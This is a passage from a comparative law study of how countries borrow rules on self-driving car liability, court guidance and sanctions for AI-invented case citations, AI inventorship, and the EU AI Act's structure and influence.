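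British law leaves the person inside with much less responsibility. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat of an authorised car is a "user-in-charge", not a driver, while the car drives itself. They must be fit and licensed to drive, and must take over when the car gives them proper warning, but they cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator deals with the Authorised Self-Driving Entity, the company that put the car forward for approval. For a vehicle with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, a licensed operator oversees the journey and the people inside are only passengers, according to SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project*.

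France divides liability in a similar way, but through criminal law. A 2021 ordinance, which took effect in September 2022 after Article 34 bis came into force, exempts drivers from liability for driving offences while the system is in control and they are using it as instructed. If the system then kills or injures someone through a fault in its driving, the manufacturer can face criminal charges.

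Japan, which belongs only to the Geneva Convention, allowed level 3 cars from April 2020. In 2022 its parliament created permits for level 4 services, which have been available since April 2023. Operators must appoint a supervisor to monitor the vehicles, usually remotely, an arrangement similar to the one Germany adopted in 2021. However, the two governments could easily have thought of a remote supervisor independently, and the supervisor's duties differ in detail between the two countries.

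Singapore amended its traffic law in 2017 to let the transport minister write special rules for self-driving vehicle trials and exempt them from parts of that law. The amendments did not settle who legally counts as the driver. A company running a trial must have liability insurance or deposit at least S$1.5 million with the transport authority. This approach suited a small state with a shortage of bus drivers and no car industry, because Singapore could welcome foreign companies first and settle the permanent law later.

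### One crash under German and British rules

Suppose Anna owns a level 3 car and lets it drive itself on a motorway while she answers emails. The car fails to recognise a road worker, gives her no warning, hits him and runs into a barrier. The worker's injuries cost €300,000 and Anna's cost €40,000.

In Germany the worker has a simple claim against Anna as the car's keeper, the person who uses the car at their own expense and decides how it is used. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, a keeper must pay for injuries that arise from the operation of the vehicle, even if nobody was careless. The main defence is an outside event such as a natural disaster, and a software failure doesn't count. The worker can claim directly from Anna's insurer, which pays the €300,000. The 2017 reform left this system, which dates from 1909, almost unchanged, but it doubled the limit on a keeper's liability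 for deaths and injuries in one accident from €5 million to €10 million if an automated system caused the harm.

Anna is worse off. She cannot claim against herself as keeper, and a driver has no claim under section 7 anyway. She would need to sue the manufacturer and prove that the car was defective, unless she has bought extra insurance for her own injuries.

British law had no equivalent of the German keeper's liability. A road accident victim normally has to prove that a driver was negligent, and Anna was doing what the rules allowed. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The worker gets his €300,000 without proving that anyone was at fault. The insurer must also compensate Anna, as the insured person, though not for damage to the car. She would lose her claim if the accident happened wholly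 because she negligently let the car drive itself when she should not have, and the policy can exclude her if she knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

In both countries the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This may be harder in Britain, where the commissions doubted in 2018 that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied without a physical product. From 9 December 2026, an EU directive requires Germany and the other member states to treat software as a product for liability purposes.

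If Anna had ignored a request to take over, German law would treat her as a careless driver, so she could personally owe the worker compensation and be prosecuted for negligent injury. In Britain, she would lose her immunity once the time allowed for taking over ran out. Her insurer would very probably pay the worker in either country.

The British part of the example is still hypothetical. The 2018 Act is in force, but according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, self-driving vehicles are not expected to be authorised under the 2024 Act until the second half of 2027.

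France and Japan are closer to Germany in their rules on who pays the victim. France's 1985 road accidents law makes a vehicle's driver or custodian compensate victims even if the driver or custodian was not at fault. The idea of a custodian comes from French case law on strict liability for things. Under a Japanese law of 1955, whoever puts a car to use for their own benefit is liable unless they prove, among other things, that the car had no defect. Neither country needed a special compensation rule for self-driving cars.

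Liability laws differ by legal family, but inherited law explains the difference better than recent copying. Continental countries made car owners liable without proof of fault generations before self-driving cars, while England left road accidents to the law of negligence. New Zealand is an exception among common law countries. Since 1974, a state scheme there has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, so a road worker hit by a robotaxi in Auckland would not need to sue for his injuries.

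### What the British drafters borrowed

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission are independent public bodies set up in 1965 to recommend changes in the law. In 2018 the government asked them to review the law on self-driving vehicles. They published three consultation papers and, in January 2022, a final report. The official notes to the 2024 Act list the consultation papers in *Related documents* (2024), so readers can trace an idea from a foreign paper into a British statute.

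The most important example is the legal concept of a company that answers for the driving. Australia's National Transport Commission proposed legal duties for an "automated driving system entity" (ADSE) in 2017, and Australian ministers approved the concept in May 2018 (National Transport Commission, *Changing driving laws to support automated vehicles*, 2018). Six months later the British commissions wrote that they had "borrowed the concept", and they kept the Australian name and abbreviation. By their final report the name had become Authorised Self-Driving Entity (ASDE).

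Later British documents obscure the ASDE's Australian origin. A UK government policy paper calls it "a new legal actor proposed by the Law Commissions", so a reader who started there would credit the idea to Britain. If a similar company appears in another Commonwealth country's statute, researchers will have to check whether the drafters read the British or the Australian version.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission also noted that a draft uniform law for the US states had a similar registered "provider". In a summary of their *Automated Vehicles*, they asked the public whether to copy another rule from that draft, which they named as the source. Under this rule, if a human grabs the wheel to avoid a crash that the system has caused, the system is treated as still driving until the danger is over. The commissions also described California's self-certification and an Australian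 plan for companies to certify their own systems against fixed criteria. Britain decided against relying on either, since the 2024 Act leaves approval to the government.

The 2018 paper also covers a country outside the common law, in a section on Germany's approach to what people may do behind the wheel while the car drives itself. But the documented borrowing is from Australia. Research on company law would predict that common law drafters take ideas from one another, but it would also predict that Australia copies Britain, and here Britain borrowed from its former colony.

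British drafters also had to make the new law work in two legal traditions, because Scotland has a mixed legal system. The 2018 paper treats England and Scotland separately on matters such as obstructing a vehicle, damaging it or taking it without permission, but makes one set of proposals for both on safety approval, the user-in-charge and the ADSE. Road traffic legislation was already largely common to both, and the difference in legal tradition mattered mainly where the new rules involved older crimes.

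### Did other countries copy Britain?

Australia has since borrowed from Britain in turn. The 2024 Australian consultation paper proposes to make it an offence to describe an ordinary car as "driverless" or "self-driving", and says the rules would be similar to those in Britain's bill. Britain was still completing these rules in 2026. On 7 July, the government responded to its consultation on protected marketing terms, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

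Australia did not adopt the British user-in-charge. Its plan uses SAE's term "fallback-ready user" for the person in a level 3 car, who must stay in the driving seat, hold the right licence and respond to a request to take over. In 2024 officials asked the public whether a level 4 car should always carry somebody capable of driving. Britain had asked much the same question in 2018, but the Australian paper does not use the British term. For remote operation, Britain has a separate licensed operator for vehicles with no user-in-charge, while Australia's first option makes the ADSE responsible and the alternative would use a separate company.

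Australia plans to require companies to ensure safety "so far as reasonably practicable", a phrase from workplace safety law, which Australian states modelled on a British Act of 1974. The drafters probably took the phrase from Australian statutes rather than directly from British law.

Australia supplied the concept for a British Act but still has no law of its own. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles* states that current laws do not allow automated vehicles on public roads, except in trials. According to the National Transport Commission, ministers agreed in November 2025 to let some operate in selected places from 2027, depending on when each state and territory changes its law. Megan Sharkey, who worked on the rules for the New South Wales government, told Miller (2026), in *Driving Automation in Australia*, that the national law has a final draft but needs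 a minister to make it a priority. Tesla gave 2029 as the expected start in a submission reported in Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026).

New Zealand has not yet copied another country's law on self-driving vehicles. Its Ministry of Transport (Te Manatū Waka) published a 2022 briefing, *The impact of automated vehicles operating on Aotearoa New Zealand roads*, but marked it "Not Government Policy". The ministry's *Land transport rules reform programme 2025* mainly covers matters such as vehicle inspections, digital licences and freight. To attract tests, the government had already been telling companies for years that New Zealand law does not specifically require a driver to be present. That position and the country's accident compensation scheme gave it less reason than Britain or Australia to legislate.

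Hong Kong's road traffic amendments, in force since March 2024, create pilot licences for autonomous vehicles. The licence holder needs official approval for the vehicles and for the backup operators, who take over if something goes wrong and may work remotely. The scheme resembles Singapore's trial powers more than Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, because an official can relax ordinary traffic rules for one project at a time and there is no user-in-charge or authorised self-driving entity. Hong Kong may have copied Singapore, another common law city in Asia. But the two sets of rules share no distinctive wording, and any small, crowded place that wanted tests before a permanent law might have done the same.

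Switzerland is the most likely case of copying within the civil law family. It changed its road traffic law in March 2023, and the detailed rules took effect on 1 March 2025. Drivers may let an approved system take over on motorways, and driverless vehicles may run on routes approved by the cantons if an operator in a control centre monitors them. Both rules resemble German law, and Swiss officials can read the German acts without a translation. But the Swiss call the remote human an "operator" rather than a technical supervisor. Switzerland also helped to propose Article 34 bis, so its officials knew the problem as well as the Germans did, and it already had its own strict liability for keepers, so it did not need to copy that from Germany. The German influence is likely but less well documented than the Australian influence on Britain.

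Drafters elsewhere can read the British commissions' papers for free in English, and other common law places, including Ireland, Hong Kong and New Zealand, have similar bodies. A law reform committee in Singapore examined foreign rules, including Britain's insurance rule, in a 2020 report on liability for accidents involving autonomous cars. But Singapore has kept its trial rules without copying the British insurance rule. So far, law commissions' use of foreign ideas is better documented than the adoption of their own ideas abroad.

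### Carmakers, trials and treaties

Treaty membership explains part of the timing. Nevada and Singapore, which legislated early, were not bound by the Vienna Convention, and neither was Britain when it declared road tests lawful in 2015. Germany waited for the first Vienna amendment and France for the second. The looser Geneva Convention made early laws easier but did not cause them. Japan, a civil law country that belongs only to the Geneva Convention, allowed level 3 cars three years after Germany. Spain, in the same position, was slower still, as were Ireland and Australia among the common law countries.

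Industry interests explain more about which countries acted than legal tradition does. Germany and Japan make cars, and their governments wrote level 3 rules that domestic manufacturers could use. Honda began leasing the first approved level 3 car in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz was offering its system in Germany, California and Nevada by 2024. Australia's last car factories closed in 2017. In Britain, the government first planned to extend motor policies to cover product liability, but after insurers objected, it switched to a rule that the insurer pays first.

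Competition to host trials pushed in the same direction across legal families. British ministers wanted their country to lead the world in new forms of transport, and Singapore and New Zealand advertised their openness to tests. British permits for automated passenger services, the part of the 2024 Act that matters most to robotaxi companies, came into force on 15 May 2026, more than a year before the rest of the regime is due, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). However, Sharkey said that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had made the New South Wales government more willing to look at proposals but had not sped up the law, partly because of the state election in March 2027.

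Technical standards now depend even less on legal family. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations agreed a global regulation on automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* lists Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States among its supporters, and Australia plans to adopt it as a national standard. Carmakers can therefore expect much the same safety tests in Australia as in Japan. National laws will still decide whether the person in the driver's seat legally counts as the driver, which company the police can pursue and whether an injured person's insurer pays.

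## Court guidance and rulings on the use of AI

The law reform bodies that studied self-driving vehicles in Britain and Australia read each other's papers, and common law judges have read each other's decisions for much longer. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases that sound real, an error known as hallucination, and since 2023 lawyers and litigants in common law countries have cited these cases in court. Judges could respond by issuing guidance or penalising lawyers who cited them, without waiting for legislation.

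### Two texts, five days apart

New Zealand's judges received guidelines on generative AI on 7 December 2023, and judges in England and Wales received theirs on 12 December. The Courts of New Zealand's *Guidelines for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Tribunals* (2023) and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2023) both have seven parts, which cover the same subjects in the same order.

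| Part | Common to both | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding the tools | Chatbots predict likely words and do not consult authoritative databases | New Zealand warns that chatbots have seen little New Zealand law, England that they lean on US law |
| 2. Confidentiality | Enter nothing that is not already public, and switch off the chat history | New Zealand adds court orders that suppress names or facts |
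| 3. Accuracy | Check everything, because chatbots invent cases and get facts wrong | New Zealand adds that a chatbot may confirm a false answer when asked |
| 4. Bias | Output reflects the training data | New Zealand adds Māori and Pasifika values |
| 5. Security | Use work devices, a work email address and any paid subscription | England warns against companies that resell other firms' AI |
| 6. The judge's own use | Judges generally need not disclose it | England stresses that judges are personally responsible |
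| 7. Use by others | Remind lawyers to verify, and ask litigants what they checked | England notes that lawyers have long used some AI tools without difficulty |

Much of the wording is the same too. Both texts contain the same sentence warning that chatbots may "make up fictitious cases, citations or quotes". Both list the same five signs that a chatbot wrote a document, including American spelling and references to overseas cases. Both also tell judges to protect "the court/tribunals' security", with the same misplaced apostrophe.

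New Zealand probably wrote its guidelines first. Its judiciary set up an advisory group in April 2023 whose first priority was to prepare them, according to RNZ's *Group to look at how artificial intelligence could intersect with the courts* (2023). Tilley reported in *NZ AI guidelines in progress* the same year that a draft would soon go out for consultation, so English judges could have seen one well before December. The English list of warning signs also mentions foreign material twice, once in brackets after "unfamiliar citations" and again under overseas cases, as if somebody had added to an existing list. But neither text credits the other, and both could derive from a third document.

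### Later guidance

On 20 December 2023, Canada's Federal Court published principles that differ from the English and New Zealand texts. The court promised not to use AI to decide cases without first consulting the public, and it required parties to declare any AI-generated content in their documents.

Hong Kong's judiciary issued guidelines for its judges in July 2024. Singapore's courts issued a guide for lawyers and litigants later that year, parts of which resemble the English text. Under the English guidance, lawyers have a "professional obligation" to ensure that what they put before the court is "accurate and appropriate", while under Singapore's guide they have a "professional obligation" to ensure that it is "independently verified, accurate, true, and appropriate". Such short phrases are weak evidence of copying by themselves, and Singapore's drafters added rules of their own, including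 a ban on using one AI tool to check another.

The best drafting record comes from Australia, where the *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* acknowledge a review of recent guidelines from "other common law courts". The New South Wales rule is stricter than the English one. Judges in New South Wales may not use generative AI to write their reasons or analyse evidence, whereas the English guidance of 2023 accepts it as a "potentially useful secondary tool". In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India also barred district judges from using AI to reach findings or write orders. Common law courts evidently look to their own legal family for guidance, but they do not always adopt it.

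### Invented cases

The first well-known ruling on invented cases came from a federal court in New York. In *Mata v Avianca*, a lawyer for an injured airline passenger filed a document that ChatGPT had written, and neither the airline's lawyers nor Judge Castel could find several of the cases in it. When the judge ordered the lawyer to produce the cases, the lawyer asked ChatGPT for summaries and filed those. In June 2023 the judge called the legal analysis in one summary "gibberish" and fined two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

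Two years later the High Court of England and Wales, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), ruled on two such cases together. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man against a London council had cited nonexistent cases. In the other, a solicitor had relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations in that case, 18 were to nonexistent cases, one of them attributed to the judge who was due to read the filing.

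The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, just as they would check a trainee's work. It set out penalties ranging from a public reprimand and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, for deliberate deception, referral to the police, and said that a reprimand alone would rarely be enough. Both lawyers were reported to their regulators.

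The judgment helped other courts partly because it collected so much material. Its summary of the advice to English judges, reissued as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), repeats the 2023 New Zealand sentence about made-up cases. An appendix lists 14 foreign rulings: nine American, three Canadian, one Australian and one from New Zealand. None comes from a civil law country. The appendix wrongly gives the *Mata* penalty as $5,000 for each lawyer and for the firm. A later judge who repeats that error probably relied on the English court's account of *Mata*.

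A South African court relied on *Ayinde* within 24 days of the ruling. While writing a judgment about a precious metals licence in *Northbound Processing v. SA Diamond Regulator*, Acting Judge Smit (2025) found that two cases cited for key propositions did not exist. The barrister responsible had used a subscription tool that its makers claimed was trained only on South African law. Smit set out six points from *Ayinde* and held that they applied "with equal force in South Africa".

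Smit referred the matter to the lawyers' regulator, as the court had done in *Mavundla*, an earlier South African case involving invented cases. South Africa's code of judicial conduct also obliges judges to report serious misconduct, so *Ayinde* did not decide the outcome. But this English ruling on lawyers' duties was easy to use because South Africa's courts and procedure owe much to England.

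Foreign law did more of the work in the Singapore High Court's *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (2025). A lawyer had cited an invented case about moneylending, then described it as a clerical error and later as a "placeholder". The assistant registrar, Tan Yu Qing, ordered him to pay the other side S$800 himself. She applied a three-stage test from an English decision of 1994:

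1. Did the lawyer act improperly, unreasonably or negligently?
2. Did this cause the other side unnecessary costs?
3. Is it just, in all the circumstances, to make the lawyer pay?

Singapore's Court of Appeal adopted the test in 1997, so it now binds the country's lower courts, although it comes from a foreign ruling that Singapore's judges were once free to ignore. Tan also followed an Australian court in leaving out the fake case's name so that nobody would reuse it. To judge how serious the conduct was, Tan used a Canadian ruling, a Florida ruling and *Ayinde*.

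In the Singapore High Court's *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another* (2026), the judge quoted *Ayinde* directly and discussed three Australian rulings from July to September 2025. One of those rulings also quotes *Ayinde* at length, and another cites an earlier one of the three.

The Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone in the United Arab Emirates, has its own common law court, although the country's general law is based on codes. In 2025, Justice Paul Heath, a former New Zealand judge, ordered a law firm in that court to pay costs for unchecked AI research. *Sajid Suleman successful in landmark ADGM AI case*, published by the winning barrister's chambers, Outer Temple Chambers, reports that he reviewed rulings by other common law courts, in particular *Ayinde* and Ontario's *Ko v Li*. The duties the article draws from that review, such as ensuring "human review",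 repeat the Ontario judge's sentences word for word.

| Ruling | Date | Foreign courts cited on AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| England, *Ayinde* | 6 June 2025 | United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand |
| South Africa, *Northbound* | 30 June 2025 | England |
| Singapore, *Tajudin* | 29 September 2025 | England, Canada, United States, Australia |
| Abu Dhabi Global Market, *Arabyads* | 2025 | Mainly England and Canada |
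| Singapore, *Tan Hai Peng* | 6 March 2026 | England, Australia |

The table includes no civil law court, but its five rulings, all in English, are a small sample. The largest collection of such rulings, Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, cannot be used to enlarge the sample because it records penalties but not which courts cited which. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, along with a few where this was only alleged. It held 719 cases by January 2026, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), and 1,545 by 4 June, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

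Most of the cases are American. Of 50 consecutive entries that Charlotin lists for late April and early May 2026, 46 came from courts in the United States. Yet all four of the later rulings in the table cite the English decision, *Ayinde*, and only one is known to cite American ones. The number of rulings therefore doesn't explain which ones foreign courts cite. *Ayinde* came from a senior judge, included a convenient survey of other countries and applied rules on lawyers' costs that Commonwealth courts already shared.

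Invented citations also appear where judges rely less on precedent. Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because it rested on authorities that did not exist. When a lawyer cited invented sources to a family court in Cologne in 2025, the judge pointed to the German statute on lawyers' professional duties, which forbids them to knowingly spread falsehoods. Because German legislation already contains this rule, German judges have little need for *Ayinde*.

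### Can an AI be an inventor?

Stephen Thaler's patent applications required courts in both legal families to decide whether an AI can be an inventor. He named his AI system DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. South Africa granted a patent in July 2021, but its patent office checks only formalities. Days later, a single Australian judge accepted that an AI could be an inventor, but an appeal court reversed his decision in April 2022.

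Courts in the United States, New Zealand, Britain, Germany, Japan and Switzerland later held that an inventor must be human, as did the European Patent Office's board of appeal. The New Zealand judge considered the British and Australian rulings, but an American appeal court dismissed the South African patent in one sentence because that country's patent office "was not interpreting our Patent Act".

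In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Thaler name himself as the inventor, with a note that he had prompted DABUS, and in 2025 a Swiss court accepted him as inventor. Civil law as such does not explain these outcomes, because Thaler had offered those courts the option of naming him, whereas in Britain he insisted that he was not the inventor. Patent statutes in both common law and civil law countries already assumed a human inventor, so judges could reach the same result whether or not they read one another's rulings.

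### Brazil and Colombia

In Latin America, judicial councils, the bodies that administer the courts, have written the rules on AI for judges. Brazil's National Council of Justice adopted its first resolution on AI in August 2020, more than three years before the New Zealand guidelines. The resolution's preamble cites the ethical charter on AI in courts that a Council of Europe commission had adopted in December 2018. Brazil is not a member of the Council of Europe and was not obliged to use the charter.

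The council replaced that resolution in March 2025 to deal with generative AI. The new resolution sorts the courts' AI systems by risk and bans some outright, such as those that predict crimes from a person's character or rank people by social behaviour. The EU AI Act contains similar bans, and Brazil's Congress was debating a risk-based AI law at the time, so the council could have taken the idea from either. Judges may use chatbots as an aid but must review the output and remain responsible for the decision.

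Colombia's rules on AI in courts began with a January 2023 case in Cartagena, in which a judge had to decide whether an autistic child's insurer could charge fees for his therapy. The judge asked ChatGPT legal questions and included its answers in his ruling. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in August 2024, in judgment T-323, and found that the judge had not violated due process because he had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. But it warned that AI must never replace a judge's own reasoning. The court listed principles such as transparency, privacy and human control, drawing on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and on EU law. It also ordered the council that runs the judiciary to write guidelines, which the council adopted in December 2024.

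Colombia took almost two years to issue general rules after the Cartagena ruling, and Brazil took about twenty months to turn a European charter into its own rules. A South African judgment cited *Ayinde* within 24 days. The slower route produced stronger rules, since Brazil's resolution binds every court in the country except the Supreme Federal Court. No South African judge has to follow *Ayinde*, and the New Zealand and English guidelines are only advice. A foreign ruling can become binding later, as the English costs test did in Singapore, but only once a higher court in the other country adopts it.

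## The EU AI Act as a text to copy

The uses of AI that Brazil's judicial council banned in the courts are much like those that the EU bans for everyone. The EU's bans are part of the AI Act, a general law on AI that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, and the EU publishes it in 24 languages. Drafters in Kenya, Senegal, Mozambique and Peru can each copy from an official version in a language they use for legislation. Language steered earlier drafters towards Britain, France or Spain, but these drafters can all use the same EU law.

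### What the Act contains

Article 3 of the EU AI Act lists 68 definitions. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This covers chatbots and programs that learned from past loans how to score borrowers, but generally not spreadsheets that apply a formula a person entered.

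The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. If a software firm in Nairobi sells a hotel chain in Lisbon a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider because it developed the program and sells it under its own name. The hotel chain is the deployer because it uses the program in its business. The Act covers the Kenyan firm because it sells in the EU, and gives it most of the duties.

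How much work depends on the risk. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, distinguishes four levels. Most AI systems pose little risk and carry no special duties. Some, such as chatbots, carry a duty of transparency, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems must meet detailed requirements, and the Act bans a few practices outright. The original eight bans cover:

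- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques
- exploiting weaknesses such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting crimes from a person's profile alone
- scraping facial images in bulk to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in schools
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce traits such as race or religion
- live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions

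Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because of its use. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists such uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (for example, ranking job applicants), essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites an estimate that 5–15% of the EU's AI market would be high-risk.

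Once these rules apply, the Nairobi firm will have to manage the program's risks, check its training data for bias, write technical documentation, and design the program to keep records and allow human oversight. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the program meets the requirements, and attach the CE mark, the label on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the program and correct any faults. The hotel chain must follow the firm's instructions, assign somebody to oversee the program, and tell applicants that it is being used.

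Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

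Fines rise with a company's worldwide turnover. *Article 99*, a summary by the software consultancy INNOQ, gives three maximums: €35 million or 7% of turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for supplying false information. Large companies face whichever amount is higher and small ones whichever is lower. For a banned practice, a company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €140 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million up to €350,000.

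### Markers to look for in a foreign bill

Some of these features are much better evidence of copying than others. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, points out that the Act's definition of an AI system came from the OECD. A bill with the same definition may have taken it from the OECD rather than from the Act.

| Marker | What to look for | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
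| Definition of AI | "Machine-based system" that "infers" how to generate outputs | Weak, because the OECD uses the same words |
| Roles | "Provider" and "deployer", with "placing on the market" and "putting into service" | Moderate, and stronger if all four terms appear |
| Bans | The EU's practices in the EU's order | Strong if the exceptions match too |
| High-risk uses | The eight areas of Annex III | Strong if details match, such as the exemption for fraud detection under credit scoring |
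| Conformity assessment | Notified bodies, harmonised standards, a mark like the CE mark | Strong, especially in a country that has none of these |
| General-purpose models | "Systemic risk" and the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations | Strong |
| Fines | A percentage of worldwide turnover | Weak, because the GDPR and EU competition law use the same method |

The markers can also date a copy, as the word "oppressive" dates copies of British company law. The Commission's 2021 proposal called the deployer a "user", defined AI by a list of programming techniques, set the highest fine at 6% of turnover and had no rules on general-purpose models. A bill with those features probably came from the proposal, not the final Act. The comparison works best with the EU version in the bill's own language.

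*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) applies a different checklist, with eleven measures including sanctions, enforcement and public consultation, to texts from the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil. The checklist is a good guide to how similarly the laws would work, but it cannot trace their origin, because two laws can score the same without sharing a sentence.

Article 13 of Brazil's AI bill, as first introduced in 2023, requires a supplier to make a preliminary assessment to classify a system's degree of risk before its "placing on the market or use in service". These two terms match the EU's almost exactly. Brazil's consumer code already had a phrase about putting products on the market, but "use in service" has no equally obvious local source. The word for supplier, *fornecedor*, is weaker evidence of copying because the consumer code has used it since 1990.

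The Brazilian drafters evidently knew the EU text, but they used its vocabulary for a procedure of their own. EU legislators decided in advance which uses are high-risk, and a provider needs to document its own classification only if it argues that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. The Brazilian clause would have required an assessment of every system.

### A product safety law

Copying the whole Act is harder than copying its terms, because the EU built it on its product-safety system, which also covers goods such as toys and lifts. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, trace this choice to the limits on the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it authority, and the aim of protecting fundamental rights does not by itself give it that authority. It can, however, harmonise rules for the single market under Article 114 of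 the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The drafters therefore treated AI systems as products and added risks to fundamental rights to the health and safety risks that product law already covered.

Three sets of institutions make product safety law work. European standards bodies, which are private organisations, write the technical detail in harmonised standards. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, a provider that follows these standards can presume that it meets the Act's requirements. Notified bodies are testing and certification organisations that governments approve to carry out outside checks. Market surveillance authorities inspect products already on sale and can order them off the market.

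If Ghana's parliament copied the duty to make high-risk systems appropriately accurate, it would get the phrase without the standard for measuring accuracy. It could accept European standards that Ghanaians had no part in writing, pay for its own, or leave the matter to a regulator. If it also copied the references to notified bodies, they might be as useless as the notaries that French consultants put into the company law of Laos.

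Notified bodies are a smaller obstacle than they seem, though. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, only biometric systems among the Annex III uses currently involve them. For the other uses, including the Nairobi firm's program, providers assess their own systems. A country copying the Annex III rules would need few testing laboratories, but it would need standards, and inspectors who can tell a sound self-assessment from a poor one.

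A country that copied the Act would also copy the effects of a limit on the EU's lawmaking powers that does not bind national parliaments, which can usually legislate on rights directly. Almada and Radu argue that product safety methods protect rights badly because they measure risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. That measure works better for a lift cable than for a hiring program that slightly disadvantages thousands of applicants, none of whom could show much harm.

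### A civil law design?

Most EU members have civil law systems, and the Act resembles a civil code in one way. Its requirements are short and general, and leave others to work out what they mean in a given case. But standards bodies and companies do most of this work, whereas judges do it under a civil code. The Act's 68 definitions and the exceptions in Annex III look more like common law drafting.

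The AI Act's design comes from EU product law rather than from civil law or common law. From 1985 the EU wrote general safety requirements into its product laws and left the detail to standards bodies, because governments had taken years to agree on technical rules for each product. Britain used that system for decades and still accepts the CE mark on many goods. Ireland, a common law country, applies the AI Act directly and already had a national standards authority that acts as a notified body for medical devices. Cyprus and Malta, which have mixed legal systems and belong to the Commonwealth, also apply the Act directly.

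Ireland has to apply the Act because it is an EU member. Its experience shows that common law officials can work with such a law, but it is little evidence of whether a common law parliament would choose one. Colorado had no such obligation, yet in 2024 it passed an AI law that, according to Almada, American lawyers describe as influenced by the EU's approach.

### The debate on the Act's influence

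Siegmann and Anderljung made the best-known early forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT and two years before the Act took its final form. They tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would spread through companies and through foreign legislation. They expected companies to sell EU-compliant medical devices and staff management software elsewhere, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, whose markets are more regional. In their view, governments might copy the Act because they considered it good, because the EU promoted it in negotiations or through trade rules, or because their companies already complied. Countries that trade heavily with the EU seemed most likely to do so.

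Almada and Radu also expected the Act to spread, but worried that countries adopting it would take on its weak protection of rights. They criticised the EU for steering the Council of Europe's AI convention towards the same approach, when a treaty on human rights could have made up for the Act's gaps.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as influence. Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* separates four things that people call the Brussels effect. EU law can apply directly to foreign companies, as it does to the firm in Nairobi. Foreign legislatures can emulate it, and Greenleaf gives Chile as an example. Companies can choose to follow it worldwide, which is what Anu Bradford mainly meant by the term. EU rules can also enter treaties and technical standards that other countries then adopt. The markers work best for emulation by legislatures, since a country that adopts EU ideas through a treaty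 may have no EU wording in its law.

Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU will set the world's AI rules. He draws on experimentalist governance, a theory in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different solutions, watch one another's results and copy selectively. He thinks it fits AI because nobody yet knows which rules work, and because the Act is mostly procedural and leaves much open. He bases this forecast on the nature of AI and the text of the Act, without data on foreign laws. The forecast can be tested, though. If he is right, bills should combine parts of the EU text with parts from elsewhere, and the EU should borrow too, as it did in a small way by using the OECD definition.

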